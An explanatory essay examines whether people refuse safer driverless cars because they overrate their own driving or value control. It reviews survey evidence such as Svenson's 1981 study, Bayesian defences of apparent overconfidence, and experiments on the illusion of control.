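# Overconfidence in human control and the reluctance to hand safety-critical decisions to machines

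## The argument that people refuse safer machines because they overrate themselves

Overconfidence is the habit of judging one's own ability, control or knowledge more favourably than the facts justify. Psychologists have studied it for about half a century, and some of their best-known evidence comes from drivers. In many surveys, most famously one that Ola Svenson published in 1981, a majority of drivers rate themselves safer or more skilled than the average driver. Psychologists call this the better-than-average effect.

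The habit began to matter in practice once machines could take over safety-critical decisions, those in which a mistake can injure or kill someone. A machine that outperforms people prevents harm only if people delegate to it, meaning they let it make and carry out the decision instead of just taking its advice. Many people would rather not, and a common explanation is that they overrate themselves and like being in charge.

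Most of the debate concerns driverless cars, which need no human driver within their service area. Partially automated cars also steer and control their speed, but a human must watch and be ready to take over.

### The steps of the argument

Slotkin (2026) presents the current form of this argument in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, an essay published in the magazine Noema in July. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and a chief medical officer at the American health system Geisinger, begins with a power cut that darkened traffic signals across a third of San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis treated the dead signals as four-way stops, as they were programmed to do, and some sent requests for confirmation to remote staff before crossing. The requests came in faster than the staff could clear them. None of the cars crashed, but cars sat at dark intersections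 with their hazard lights blinking while people filmed them, and a city supervisor called for a hearing.

Slotkin adds that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and nobody reports that as news. (His figure is somewhat high. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) quotes totals from the federal road safety agency that come to about 107 deaths a day in 2024 and, on an early estimate, 100 a day in 2025.) Slotkin attributes the double standard to people's high opinion of themselves. Nearly every driver believes they are above average, he writes, so people compare a new machine with "an idealized version of ourselves", and their demand for flawless machines slows the adoption of ones that would save lives.

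Written out in full, with the love of control included, the argument has five steps:

1. Most drivers believe that they are safer than the average driver.
2. When someone offers them a machine, they compare it with themselves and not with the average driver.
3. Being in charge makes a risk feel smaller, and people also value being in charge for its own sake.
4. They therefore refuse machines that would lower their risk.
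5. Some people die as a result.

Slotkin covers all of this except the part about control. He has a good deal to say about the difference between being safe and feeling safe, but he doesn't claim that people want to hold the wheel for its own sake. His nearest example is the seatbelt interlock of 1974, a device that American regulators required and that kept a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. It worked, drivers hated it, and Congress outlawed it within a year. Nobody had to think themselves an above-average driver to resent a car that would not start. (The interlock also malfunctioned, for instance when a heavy grocery bag set off the seat sensor, so love of control was not the only thing at work.)

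The academic version of this argument is a few years older. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) predicted that two biases would keep people out of driverless cars: an inflated view of their own driving, and a reluctance to rely on algorithms even when they perform as well as a human. They linked this reluctance to a lack of control, citing reviews in which people trusted an algorithm less when they felt they had less control over its decisions.

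The argument depends largely on people comparing a driverless car with themselves when they decide whether to get in. This is easy to miss because companies and regulators compare the car with the average driver. Waymo describes its taxis as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, pointed out that "safer than a human driver" can only mean safer than the average one, since the statistic comes from a whole population.

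A buyer can reason soundly and still refuse a safer car. In *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, Bonnefon imagines a rational customer who hears that a car is 10 percent safer than the average driver, so that it has nine accidents where average drivers have ten. An average or below-average driver would be safer in the car, but a driver who is much better than average would be less safe in it and is right to refuse. Bonnefon says the customer has probably overrated his own driving. On this argument, people who refuse are reasoning correctly from a false estimate of their own skill. If most of them were in fact as good as they think, the argument would largely fail.

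A lower crash rate per mile means fewer deaths only if people travel roughly as far as before, so refusing safer cars does not necessarily lead to more deaths. In an example from Bonnefon, human drivers cover a billion miles a year and kill seven people, while self-driving cars would kill five over the same distance. If people found being driven so pleasant that they travelled twice as far, ten would die.

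### What the terms mean

"Overconfidence" covers several different mistakes. Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three of them, and two matter here. (The third, overprecision, is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate.)

*Overestimation* is believing that one's performance is better, or one's control over an outcome greater, than it is. A driver who expects to have two crashes in a million miles but has four overestimates her driving.

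*Overplacement* is ranking oneself above one's true position among other people. A driver who ranks himself among the safest tenth of motorists overplaces himself if half of them crash less often than he does. The better-than-average effect does not necessarily reflect overplacement. As Moore and Healy note, a majority can be better than the average if the scores are lopsided, though never better than the median.

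Moore and Healy found that people who overestimate their own performance tend to underrate themselves relative to others, and vice versa. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate how well they did but still believe they did better than others, because they underestimate other people even more. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others. Moore and Healy count driving among the easier domains, so a driver might estimate her own crash rate accurately, or even too high, and still overrate herself relative to others because she thinks they drive much worse than they do.

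The *illusion of control* is the belief that one's actions influence an outcome more than they do. Langer (1975) named it in *The Illusion of Control* and defined it as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective probability would warrant. She predicted that features of skilled activity, such as choice, familiarity and competition, would make people too confident when the outcome depends only on chance. A driver stopped at a red light has this illusion if he feels that holding the wheel makes the car behind less likely to hit him.

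The *control premium* is what a person gives up, in money or safety, to make a decision personally. A commuter gives up some safety in this way if she accepts that a driverless taxi would be slightly safer than her own driving but drives anyway because she likes to. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012) distinguishes this preference for control from the illusion of control, which is a mistaken belief. Better information might correct such a belief, but it gives the commuter no reason to stop liking to drive.

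*Algorithm aversion* is choosing a human judge over an algorithm that performs as well or better, as when a passenger picks a human taxi driver over a driverless car with the same crash record. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* and illustrated one cause with the example of a drive to work. A driver who leaves her usual route on a hunch and arrives 20 minutes late dismisses the mistake. If her GPS made the same mistake, she might well stop trusting it.

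Unlike the other terms, algorithm aversion describes a choice rather than a reason for it. Saying that people avoid driverless cars because of algorithm aversion explains very little unless we also know what causes the aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute it to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

### A rule for deciding when to delegate

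A simple rule shows how these pieces fit together. A person delegates when

M + K < S

where S is the crash rate they believe they have, M is the crash rate they believe the machine has, and K is their control premium in the same units. If the unit is crashes per million miles, a K of 0.5 means that the person would put up with an extra half a crash per million miles for the sake of doing the driving.

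Suppose a driver has 4 crashes per million miles but believes she has 2. A machine that could drive for her has 3, and she believes that figure. Even if she doesn't care about being in control, she will refuse the machine because she thinks it would crash more often than she does. Her refusal leaves her with one more crash per million miles than she would have had with the machine.

If the machine improves to 1.3 crashes per million miles, she delegates only if 1.3 + K is less than 2, so K must be below 0.7. A driver with the same beliefs and a K of 1 would still drive himself. He would have 2.7 more crashes per million miles than the machine, although he would think the difference was only 0.7.

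The usual explanations for refusal change different terms. Overrating oneself lowers S, and so does the illusion of control when it makes a driver think being at the wheel keeps her safer than it does. Distrust of the machine raises M, and love of control raises K. Any of these is enough to cause a refusal on its own, as three imaginary drivers show. Each driver's true rate is 4 crashes per million miles, and the machine's is 3.

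| Driver | S (own rate, as believed) | M (machine's rate, as believed) | K (control premium) | M + K | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates her own driving | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Refuses |
| Distrusts the machine | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | Refuses |
| Likes to drive | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Refuses |

An observer who sees only the decisions can't tell these drivers apart, and each forgoes the same reduction of one crash per million miles. But they would respond differently to evidence. The driver who overrates herself would change her mind if she saw an accurate account of her own record. That account would do nothing for the driver who distrusts the machine, because he is already right about his own record and needs convincing about the machine's. The driver who likes to drive is right about both records, so neither kind of evidence would change that driver's mind.

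The last driver may not be making a mistake. Owens and colleagues remark that losses from wrong beliefs are easy to count as harm, but it is much less clear that losses from a preference for control should be. The question is harder for driving than for their experiment, which concerned money, because some of the extra crashes will injure other people.

Overplacement affects the rule in a less obvious way. Suppose a driver knows that she has 4 crashes per million miles, which is also the true average, but believes that the average is 8. She sees a car advertised as 25 percent safer than the average driver, which makes its true rate 3. She calculates the rate as 6, compares that with her own 4, and refuses the car. She judges her own driving correctly, but her overestimate of other drivers' crash rate has raised M. She would have accepted the same car if it had been advertised as having 3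 crashes per million miles.

Overconfidence can explain less of people's reluctance as machines get safer. If the average is 4 crashes per million miles, a car ten times safer has 0.4. A driver who believes her own crash rate is 2 would still choose the car if she accepted the claim about its safety and didn't care about control. To refuse, she would have to believe she was at least ten times safer than average. Most people who turn down a car that good must therefore doubt the claim, put a high value on driving, or both.

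People can also doubt the safety claim without being biased. According to Axios, companies report their data so inconsistently that there is no common standard for comparing their safety claims. Slotkin complains that federal rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles driven. Other grounds for distrust are weaker. He says many of the most frightening headlines come from cars with driver-assistance features that still need a human at the wheel. Readers who don't distinguish these from driverless cars will hold the crashes against driverless cars. An incident without a crash can also create distrust. Slotkin describes sitting in a Waymo stopped behind a construction dumpster, a month after he had publicly called resistance to these cars an ethical failure, and wondering whether he had been too certain.

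Few drivers could state S, M or K if asked, so the rule at best describes the choices they make. There is some evidence that people choose this way. Owens and colleagues let participants stake a $20 payment either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. More than 80 percent behaved as if they had a fixed K, betting on themselves only when the expected cost of doing so fell below a certain level. Some had a negative K and preferred to leave the outcome to their partner. A driver who would rather read than drive would have a negative K, and might accept a machine a little worse than she believes herself to be. But the partner in the experiment was another person and the stakes were small sums of money, so we can't infer from the result how large K is when the alternative is a machine and the risk is injury.

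The rule also describes someone choosing for herself, but much of the delay that worries Slotkin comes from hearings, permits and the views of people who may never have had the chance to ride in a driverless car. A city supervisor who votes on permits sets the risk for everyone on the road, so the right comparison for that vote is the average driver.

To learn why people refuse, a researcher has to measure their beliefs separately from their choices. Owens and colleagues asked participants how likely each answer was to be correct before offering them the bets, and attributed whatever the stated beliefs could not explain to the control premium. The method is good, but if it were applied to cars, K would be whatever was left over, including the effect of anything the researcher forgot to ask about. Slotkin suggests, for example, that people find a machine's errors hard to accept because there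 is often no one to blame or forgive. The researcher could not distinguish a driver who refused for that reason from one who refused because they enjoy driving.

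## How drivers rate themselves, and whether the ratings prove error

People who say that most drivers think they are safer than average are usually thinking of Svenson's *Are We All Less Risky and More Skillful Than Our Fellow Drivers?* (1981). Svenson asked students in Sweden and the United States to rank their own driving against that of the other people in the experiment, with one group ranking their safety and another their skill. He told them that somebody in the room had to be the safest driver and somebody the least safe, acknowledged that they could not know how the others drove, and asked for their most accurate estimate.

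Among the American drivers, 93 percent rated themselves above the median for skill and 88 percent for safety, compared with 69 percent and 77 percent of the Swedish drivers.

The 93 percent figure comes from about 40 people, though writers often quote it as if it described American drivers in general. Svenson had 161 participants, 81 of them American, and each American answered only one of the two questions, on either safety or skill. The unrounded figure for safety was 87.5 percent, which fits 35 people out of 40. That would leave 41 for the skill question, and 38 out of 41 is 93 percent. The median age of the Americans was 22.

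In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) looked through the work that cites Svenson, found no close replication with a large sample, and ran one. They recruited 1,203 licensed American drivers online in 2019 and asked each about both safety and skill. Because the participants were not in a room together, they ranked themselves among the drivers in their state.

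Each participant answered on one of three scales. On a reconstruction of Svenson's scale, which has ten bands and no middle, 93 percent put themselves above the median for safety and 91 percent for skill. The second scale added an option for exactly average. The figure for safety was still 91 percent, but the figure for skill fell to 78 percent because 15 percent chose the new option. Some of the people in Svenson's 93 percent may also have thought they were average and ticked the band just above the middle because there was no average option. The third scale ran from 1 (far below average) to 7 (far above), and the mean answers were 5.5 for safety and 5.3 for skill.

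*Comparative perceptions of driver ability* (1986) used a different way of asking, and its results agreed with the earlier surveys. Its 178 drivers rated "me as a driver" and "an average driver" on eight scales, such as dangerous to safe and foolish to wise. The pattern also appears outside driving. Koppel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2020), *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, which covered 124 published articles and found a large and robust effect.

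There is little doubt, then, about what drivers say. It is much less clear that they are wrong to say it.

### Why driving experience corrects so little

Someone who overrates her chess will soon lose some games. A driver gets far less information, because crashes are rare even for bad drivers. Science Serving Society's *How You Can Reduce Your Risk* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, illustrates this with a hypothetical average driver who has a 0.1 chance of crashing each year. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the number of crashes follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of having none in t years is

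e^(−0.1 × t)

For six and a half years this comes to e^(−0.65), or 52 percent. So an average driver has a better than even chance of covering more than 100,000 kilometres without a crash. The average still works out at one crash every ten years because some drivers make up for the lucky ones: 14 percent have two or more crashes in the same six and a half years. (A later edition of the book uses a lower American average of 0.0858 crashes a year, which stretches the even-chance period to eight years.)

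The same formula shows that a clean record proves little. A driver twice as dangerous as average has a 27 percent chance of going six and a half years without a crash, compared with 72 percent for a driver twice as safe as average. Suppose a driver starts out thinking it equally likely that she is average or twice as dangerous. After six and a half crash-free years, she should be about 66 percent confident that she is average. That is some evidence, but it took years to collect, and her driving may have changed in the meantime.

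Drivers can also learn the wrong lesson from uneventful driving. Most driving manuals advise leaving at least two seconds behind the car in front, but according to Science Serving Society, drivers following another vehicle leave an average of 1.32 seconds. They have done it for years and nothing has happened, because the car in front hardly ever brakes without warning. Drivers who do crash commonly regard it as a freak event that they could not have prevented and that won't happen again. Yet over a 60-year driving career, the hypothetical average driver can expect six crashes and has a better than 99.7 percent chance of at least one.

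Drivers become more confident with experience. In the replication by Koppel and colleagues, drivers' ratings of their own safety and skill rose with age and with years of holding a licence. In *Cognitive bias analysis of young novice drivers' observation abilities*, young drivers rated their own observation skills higher the longer they had been driving and the more often they drove. Practice improves driving, so a rise in confidence isn't a mistake in itself, but confidence would also rise if drivers learned only that they had not crashed yet.

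### When most drivers are safer than the mean

Suppose nine out of ten drivers have one crash each over some period and the tenth has eleven. The mean is two crashes, so nine of the ten would be right to say they are safer than the mean driver.

Real crash records are lopsided in this way. Elvik (2013), in *Er det mulig at flertallet av førere er sikrere enn gjennomsnittsføreren?* (Norwegian for "Is it possible that the majority of drivers are safer than the average driver?"), reanalysed several old sets of records. In one set, 26,259 of 29,531 Connecticut drivers (89 percent) had no accident between 1931 and 1933. A clean record over three years is partly luck, so to estimate how safe these drivers were in the long run, Elvik looked at their accidents over the next three years. Between 1934 and 1936 they averaged 0.101 accidents each, compared with 0.114 for all the drivers.

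In this sense, 89 percent of Connecticut's drivers were safer than average. Elvik found that most drivers were safer than the mean in all 11 data sets he examined, with the share ranging from about 60 to about 90 percent.

The higher figures somewhat overstate the share of drivers who are safer than average, because Elvik treats everyone with the same record as equally safe. The accident-free group in Connecticut had a lower average accident rate than the rest, but it must have included some dangerous drivers who had been lucky. If underlying accident rates follow a gamma distribution, a common assumption in such research, the spread of the Connecticut records implies that about 64 percent of drivers, still a clear majority, had a true rate below the mean.

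This explanation can't account for Svenson's result, because he asked people for their rank, which compares them with the median, not the mean. It does weaken the evidence from surveys that ask people to compare themselves with "the average driver", as the seven-point scale in the replication did.

Drivers who correctly believe they are safer than the mean may not be much safer. The accident-free drivers in Connecticut had 11 percent fewer accidents than average over the next three years, and in most of Elvik's data sets the majority were 10 to 20 percent safer than the mean. A machine that was 25 percent safer than the average driver would therefore be a better choice for most of these people, even though they had judged themselves correctly.

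### Rational drivers who rank themselves high

Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, argued that if people are unsure how good they are, and 90 percent say they are in the top half, it doesn't follow that at least 40 percent have made a mistake.

*Overconfidence?* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, gives an example. A population contains equal numbers of highly skilled, medium and low-skilled drivers. In any one period, a highly skilled driver never causes an accident, a medium driver causes one with probability 2/5, and a low-skilled driver with probability 4/5. The drivers all know these figures but do not know at first which type they are.

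In a group of 300 such drivers, all 100 of the highly skilled drivers would get through one period without an accident, along with 60 of the medium-skilled drivers and 20 of the low-skilled ones. In total, 180 drivers, or three fifths of the group, would have clean records.

One of the 180 can now work out where she probably stands. Of the people with a record like hers, 100 out of 180 are highly skilled, so she has a 5/9 chance (56 percent) of being in the top third. She has a 1/3 chance of being medium and a 1/9 chance of being low-skilled. Her expected chance of causing an accident in a period is

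(5/9 × 0) + (1/3 × 2/5) + (1/9 × 4/5) = 2/9

or 22 percent, compared with 40 percent for the whole population. If a researcher asks her, she should say that she is better than average. So should the other 179, and 60 percent of drivers will then have ranked themselves above average without anyone having made an error.

Eighty of the 180 drivers are not highly skilled, but none of them claimed to be certain that they were, and each should have allowed for a 44 percent chance of being in one of the lower groups. The 120 drivers who caused an accident believe they have a 2/3 chance of being low-skilled and a 1/3 chance of being medium-skilled. Averaged across all 300 drivers, these beliefs put a third of the population in each group, which matches the actual distribution.

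Accidents are much rarer in reality than in the example, so clean records are more common and less informative. A very large majority of drivers could therefore reasonably think they are slightly more likely than not to be in the better half, but they would have no good reason to be confident of it.

There is a limit to how far this reasoning can stretch. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, state it as a theorem. Suppose a fraction x of a population believe that they have at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y, where y is smaller than q. Rational people can hold these beliefs only if

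q × x ≤ y

If 70 percent of people each had at least a 50 percent chance of being in the top 30 percent, then on average at least 35 percent of the population would be in the top 30 percent, which is impossible. But almost everyone can believe, without contradiction, that they have a slightly better than even chance of being in the top half. So the finding that 93 percent of people put themselves above the median cannot prove, on its own, that any of them are mistaken.

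Claims to be well above the median are more revealing. The table applies the limit to people who placed themselves in the top 30 percent, assuming they meant they had at least an even chance of being there. The last column is half of the one before it, and any value above 30 is too high.

| Ratings | Placed themselves in the top 30% | Would have to belong there, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Svenson, Americans, safety | 82.5% | 41% |
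| Koppel and colleagues, safety, Svenson's scale | 71% | 35% |
| Koppel and colleagues, safety, scale with a midpoint | 69% | 35% |
| Koppel and colleagues, skill, Svenson's scale | 61% | 30% |
| Koppel and colleagues, skill, scale with a midpoint | 52% | 26% |

(Benoît and colleagues make the calculation for the 82.5 percent themselves, although they describe it as a rating of skill. It fits 33 of the 40 people in the safety group, and no whole number of people out of 41 gives that figure.)

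The safety ratings exceed the limit, while the skill ratings are at or below it. This is a problem for the view that drivers are perfectly rational, because safety is what matters when someone offers them a safer machine. But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Participants in the replication compared themselves with all the drivers in their state, and people who answer online surveys are not a random sample of those drivers, so 35 percent of the participants could really belong in the safest 30 percent. Svenson's participants compared themselves with one another, which rules out this explanation, but there were only 40 of them.

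Whether the ratings prove error also depends heavily on what we assume people meant by them. Benoît and colleagues give the example of a man who has never taken an IQ test. He thinks there is a 45 percent chance that his IQ is 80, a 45 percent chance that it is 110 and a 10 percent chance that it is 115. He is probably above the median of 100, so he could reasonably call himself above average. But his expected IQ is 97, so he could just as reasonably call himself below average. Drivers who rank themselves have the same choice. In *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2008) found that the 46 percent of Svenson's Americans who put their skill in the top 20 percent could all be rational if they were reporting the mean of their beliefs, but not if they were reporting the median.

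### What counts as good driving

The argument so far depends on drivers agreeing about what good driving is. In Schwitzgebel's *How Everyone Might Reasonably Believe* (2017), one driver thinks it means getting there quickly and assertively while staying safe, and another thinks it means being calm, predictable and law-abiding. If each drives by their own standard, each can be better than the other by that standard, and a whole population of such drivers could rank themselves above average without contradiction.

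Drivers who rate themselves highly seem to be partly aware that others might disagree. Roy and Liersch (2014), in *I am a better driver than you think*, found that these drivers expected other people to rate them lower than they rated themselves. According to *Most People Think Their Skills are Above Average*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, this gap closed only when the researchers told people to judge by expert guidelines. A driver who knows that others would rate her lower because they use a different standard isn't simply deluded about her driving.

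Schwitzgebel himself points out a weakness in this defence, which is that people who want to think well of themselves may choose whichever standard flatters them. A driver who weaves through traffic and then decides that good driving means quick reflexes has learned nothing about her ability. To tell whether a driver has done this, a researcher would have to find out whether she adopted her standard before or after she began driving that way.

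Differences in standards should affect ratings of skill more than ratings of safety, because people can judge safety partly by counting crashes. If these differences were the main cause of high self-ratings, people should rate their safety lower than their skill. In the replication they rated it higher, most clearly on the scale with a midpoint, where 91 percent put themselves above the median for safety and 78 percent for skill. The comparison is imperfect because the safety question, in its original wording, also asked people to "compare your own skill to the skills of other people".

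Whether a driver is safer than others also depends on how safety is measured. Elvik quotes figures for drivers aged 26 to 40. Those who drove about 1,300 kilometres a year had 72.4 accidents per million kilometres, while those who drove about 25,500 had 5.8. The people who drove least therefore had about twelve times as many accidents per kilometre, but they had fewer per year (0.092 each, compared with 0.148). Someone who rarely drives can truthfully say that she has fewer accidents than most people. But the companies that make driverless cars report crashes per mile, and on that measure she has a lot to gain from using one.

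Skilled drivers can also be unsafe. Science Serving Society describes comparisons of racing drivers, whose skill few people would deny, with other drivers of the same sex and age in the same American states. The racing drivers had more crashes and more traffic violations in all 12 comparisons, in most cases by a wide margin. (The rates are per year, so some of the difference may come from racing drivers driving farther.) *Drivers' Assessment of Their Own Driving Ability*, a Swedish survey of about 1,300 people who had held a licence for two years or less, found that drivers who rated their skill more highly also drove less defensively. A driver who turns down a safer machine because of her skill may therefore be wrong to treat that skill as a sufficient reason, even if she has judged it correctly.

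### Easy tasks and hard ones

People tend to rank themselves below others on hard tasks. This suggests that vanity isn't behind the better-than-average effect, since vanity should produce the effect on hard tasks as well as easy ones. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, concludes that people don't suffer from pervasive overplacement.

Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. A person who does well at something can't tell whether she is good at it or whether it is easy, so she attributes her success partly to each. If the task is easy, she gives herself too much credit, and so do most other people. Most driving is easy. A learner who finds after a few months that she can drive to work without incident may conclude that she has a talent for it, even though nearly everyone else on the road has found the same.

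The surveys of drivers therefore can't simply be applied to other safety-critical decisions. A doctor with a difficult diagnosis or a pilot in a rare emergency may think that colleagues would do better. Either might still refuse a machine because they overestimated their own performance, but that would be a different mistake from the one the driving surveys are supposed to show.

Easy tasks are therefore the right place to look for real overplacement, and Benoît and colleagues reported two experiments with such tasks in a 2015 journal article. In the first, 129 people recruited through Carnegie Mellon University saw sample questions from a quiz of easy puzzles, such as "Milk is to glass as soup is to what?" Before taking the quiz, they made three choices between betting on their own score and taking a random draw, each with a possible prize of $10. The first choice was between a bet on scoring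 in the top half and a draw with a 50 percent chance of winning. The second was between a bet on the top 30 percent and the same draw, and the third was between a bet on the top half and a draw with a 60 percent chance.

In the first choice, 74 percent bet on themselves. The theorem shows that this could be rational, even though it looks like overconfidence. In the second, 52 percent bet that they would be in the top 30 percent, when up to 60 percent could rationally have done so. In the third, 64 percent bet on themselves, when the limit was 83 percent. The 2008 version of the paper takes these results to mean that its participants were not overconfident.

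By 2013 the researchers had also compared the bets with the scores, and this changed their conclusion. People who think they have at least an even chance of reaching the top 30 percent should get there at least half the time, but only 33 percent of those who bet on it did. The researchers calculate that a rational population would produce a shortfall that large less than 1 percent of the time.

In the second experiment, 74 undergraduates took a five-question practice quiz and then stated the probability that they would finish in the top half on the full quiz. The payment rule gave them a reason to answer honestly, because a participant who exaggerated her chances risked giving up a lottery with better odds. If participants had been right on average, the stated probabilities would have averaged 50 percent, or nearly 52 percent allowing for rounding, but they averaged 67 percent.

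The excess came from participants who got three or four of the five practice questions right. On average, they gave themselves a 68 or 69 percent chance of finishing in the top half, but only about 40 percent did. Those who got all five right gave themselves nearly the same chance, 71 percent, and 71 percent of them finished in the top half.

Benoît and colleagues acknowledge limits to what this evidence proves. Some participants may have preferred betting on themselves to drawing a poker chip from a bag because they enjoyed having control, which would look the same as overplacement in the data. Participants also had little financial reason not to exaggerate. In the second experiment, a participant who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average. Someone who expected a test of logical ability could also have been right about her ability but wrong about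 how well the quiz measured it. Of the four other studies they regard as proper tests, two found overplacement and two did not. They say it is still unclear how common overplacement is.

These experiments refute the strongest form of the Bayesian defence, that people who rank themselves high are just making good use of what they know. They don't measure how large the error is on the road. Drivers have years of practice and the students had only five questions, but drivers get much poorer feedback, and it isn't obvious which difference matters more.

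### Comparing the ratings with actual driving

The obvious test is to compare drivers' ratings of themselves with how they drive. Elvik says that none of the surveys in which most drivers called themselves safer than average had collected accident data for the same drivers. The researchers simply assumed the answers were too optimistic. The Swedish survey of new drivers has the same problem. Its abstract says that men overestimate their skill, but the evidence came from a postal questionnaire, which can't show how well anybody drove.

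For *Does Private Information Influence Automobile Insurance Purchase Decisions?* (2014), Sloan, Robinson and Eldred surveyed drivers in eight American cities and contacted them again about a year later. The drivers rated their ability relative to other people and estimated their chance of having an accident in the coming year. Their ability ratings helped explain these estimates, and drivers who thought an accident more likely went on to have more accidents. This held even after the researchers allowed for the factors insurers use to set premiums, such as age, mileage and previous accidents, so drivers know something about their own risk that their insurers don't.

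That makes it hard to dismiss self-assessments as vanity, but it doesn't show that they are accurate. If two drivers put their chances of an accident at 2 and 4 percent when the true figures are 5 and 10 percent, their estimates are in the right order but far too low. The sample was also unusual because everyone in it drank alcohol and the researchers deliberately over-represented heavy drinkers.

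Studies that give people a driving test have mostly tested patients. In *Stroke survivors show an overestimation of their on-road driving performance*, stroke survivors rated their driving too highly immediately after tests on real roads. *Driving with a neurodegenerative disorder*, a review, reports that people with Alzheimer's disease rated their own driving higher than independent evaluators did. The results for Parkinson's disease were mixed, and in one study patients rated themselves lower than healthy drivers rated themselves.

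These illnesses can impair judgement as well as driving, so the findings may not carry over to healthy people. The experts also disagree. In one study in the review, a neurologist gave patients' driving an average mark of 8.0, a psychologist 5.7 and a driving instructor 5.1. Whether a patient's self-rating of 7 was too high or too low would therefore depend on which expert it was compared with.

Counting crashes avoids this problem, but crashes are so rare that the method can test only the self-ratings of a large group, not those of one driver. Suppose researchers followed 1,000 people who placed themselves in the safest tenth of drivers. At the American average of 0.0858 crashes per driver per year, they would have about 86 crashes in the first year. If they were twice as safe as average, they would have about 43. Chance would typically move either number by only about ten, so the two cases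 would be easy to tell apart. The researchers would also need to ask these drivers how many crashes they expected to have, because a driver can't work out from her rank alone whether a machine would crash less often than she does.

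## Why risk seems smaller to the person in control

A driver who believes that being at the wheel protects her more than it does can underestimate her crash rate, even if she doesn't think she is a better driver than other people. Langer first demonstrated this illusion of control in 1975 with lottery tickets.

*Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes Langer's best-known experiment, in which office workers bought $1 tickets for a draw. The tickets were cards with pictures of football players. Twenty-seven people chose their own card. The experimenter gave each of another 26 people a card matching one that somebody in the first group had chosen. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, while the others asked for $1.96.

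Another of the experiments more closely resembles refusing a safer machine. Nobody chose their ticket. Some people learned the three numbers on their tickets over several days, and others learned all three on the day they bought them. Langer then offered to swap each ticket for one in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people who had learned their numbers gradually, 64 percent kept the original ticket, compared with 32 percent of the others.

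Langer used games of chance because nobody can influence a fair draw. Someone who chooses her own route to work may be right to feel more confident, since she may know the roads. But choosing her own lottery ticket doesn't change her chance of winning, so any confidence she gains from it is mistaken.

But the price someone asks for a ticket doesn't directly show what she thinks its chances are. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, point out that she may ask for more because she likes the player on the card or dreads seeing it win after she sells it. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants to test whether choosing makes people feel more likely to win. Choosing did not have this effect in the first seven experiments, which used lotteries.

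The measures were sensitive enough to detect real control. In one experiment, participants decided how much of a 50-cent bonus to bet on a number. When all the numbers had the same chance of winning, people bet 18 cents on average whether they had chosen their number or received it at random. When some numbers had better chances than others, people who chose their number could pick a good one, and they bet 25 cents on average, compared with 20 cents for people given a number at random.

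Klusowski and colleagues found a small difference when they hid a dollar in one of three identical boxes and asked people how likely each box was to contain it. People who chose a box gave it a 35.6 percent chance on average, while people who were assigned one gave theirs 32.1 percent. Most participants correctly answered one in three. The difference came from a minority who seem to have favoured a particular box from the start and took it if they could choose. Monson, James and colleagues repeated the three-box test with 3,064 people in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (2024). Among those who had chosen a box, 22.0 percent thought the boxes had unequal chances, compared with 22.2 percent of those assigned a box and 20.7 percent of those who answered before anyone had a box.

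Choice by itself therefore does little, at least in simple lotteries, but Langer thought that involvement, familiarity and competition could also produce the illusion of control. Tobias-Webb, Limbrick-Oldfield and colleagues (2016), in *Let me take the wheel*, found that people were more confident in a game of chance when they had illusory control over it. Langer and Roth reported in 1975 that early wins in a game of pure chance made people think they were good at it. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a successful online replication from 2022, with a smaller effect than expected. The effect of early wins may be the most relevant of these findings for drivers, because most of them begin with a long run of trips on which nothing goes wrong.

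### The driver's seat and the passenger seat

A driver might think she is unlikely to crash for at least two reasons. She may expect things to go well for her generally, or she may expect to prevent the crash herself. In 1993 the psychologist McKenna separated the two by comparing situations in which people had control with situations in which they did not. A general optimist should feel as safe in the passenger seat as at the wheel, and as confident of not being hit from behind as of not hitting the car in front. Someone who trusts her own control should be confident only when she is driving and could prevent the crash.

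McKenna's participants thought an accident was less likely when they were driving than when they were passengers, according to the summary in *Perceived invulnerability in traffic* (2025). He found clear evidence for the illusion of control and none for general optimism. *The Optimism Bias and Traffic Accident Risk Perception* also supports his explanation, because drivers were more optimistic about avoiding the types of accident they thought were more controllable.

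Some of these people may really have been safer driving than being driven, but this can't be true of everyone. Suppose two friends take turns driving each other, and one has 2 crashes per million miles while the other has 4. The first friend is safer driving and the second is safer being driven. In any group of people who drive one another equally often on the same roads, the average risk as a driver must equal the average risk as a passenger. If the group's average estimate is lower for driving, some of its members must be wrong.

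A survey of 307 Turkish drivers by Doğan (2006), in *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relationship to Risk-Taking Behaviors*, gives another reason to doubt that skill explains the difference. The drivers rated the risks of driving differently when they imagined themselves as the driver and as a passenger. Those with a stronger illusion of control by this measure had been in more accidents, especially ones in which they had played an active part. If they had felt safer at the wheel because they drove better, they should have had fewer. (People who drive a lot might both feel more in control and have more accidents, so the illusion did not necessarily cause the crashes.)

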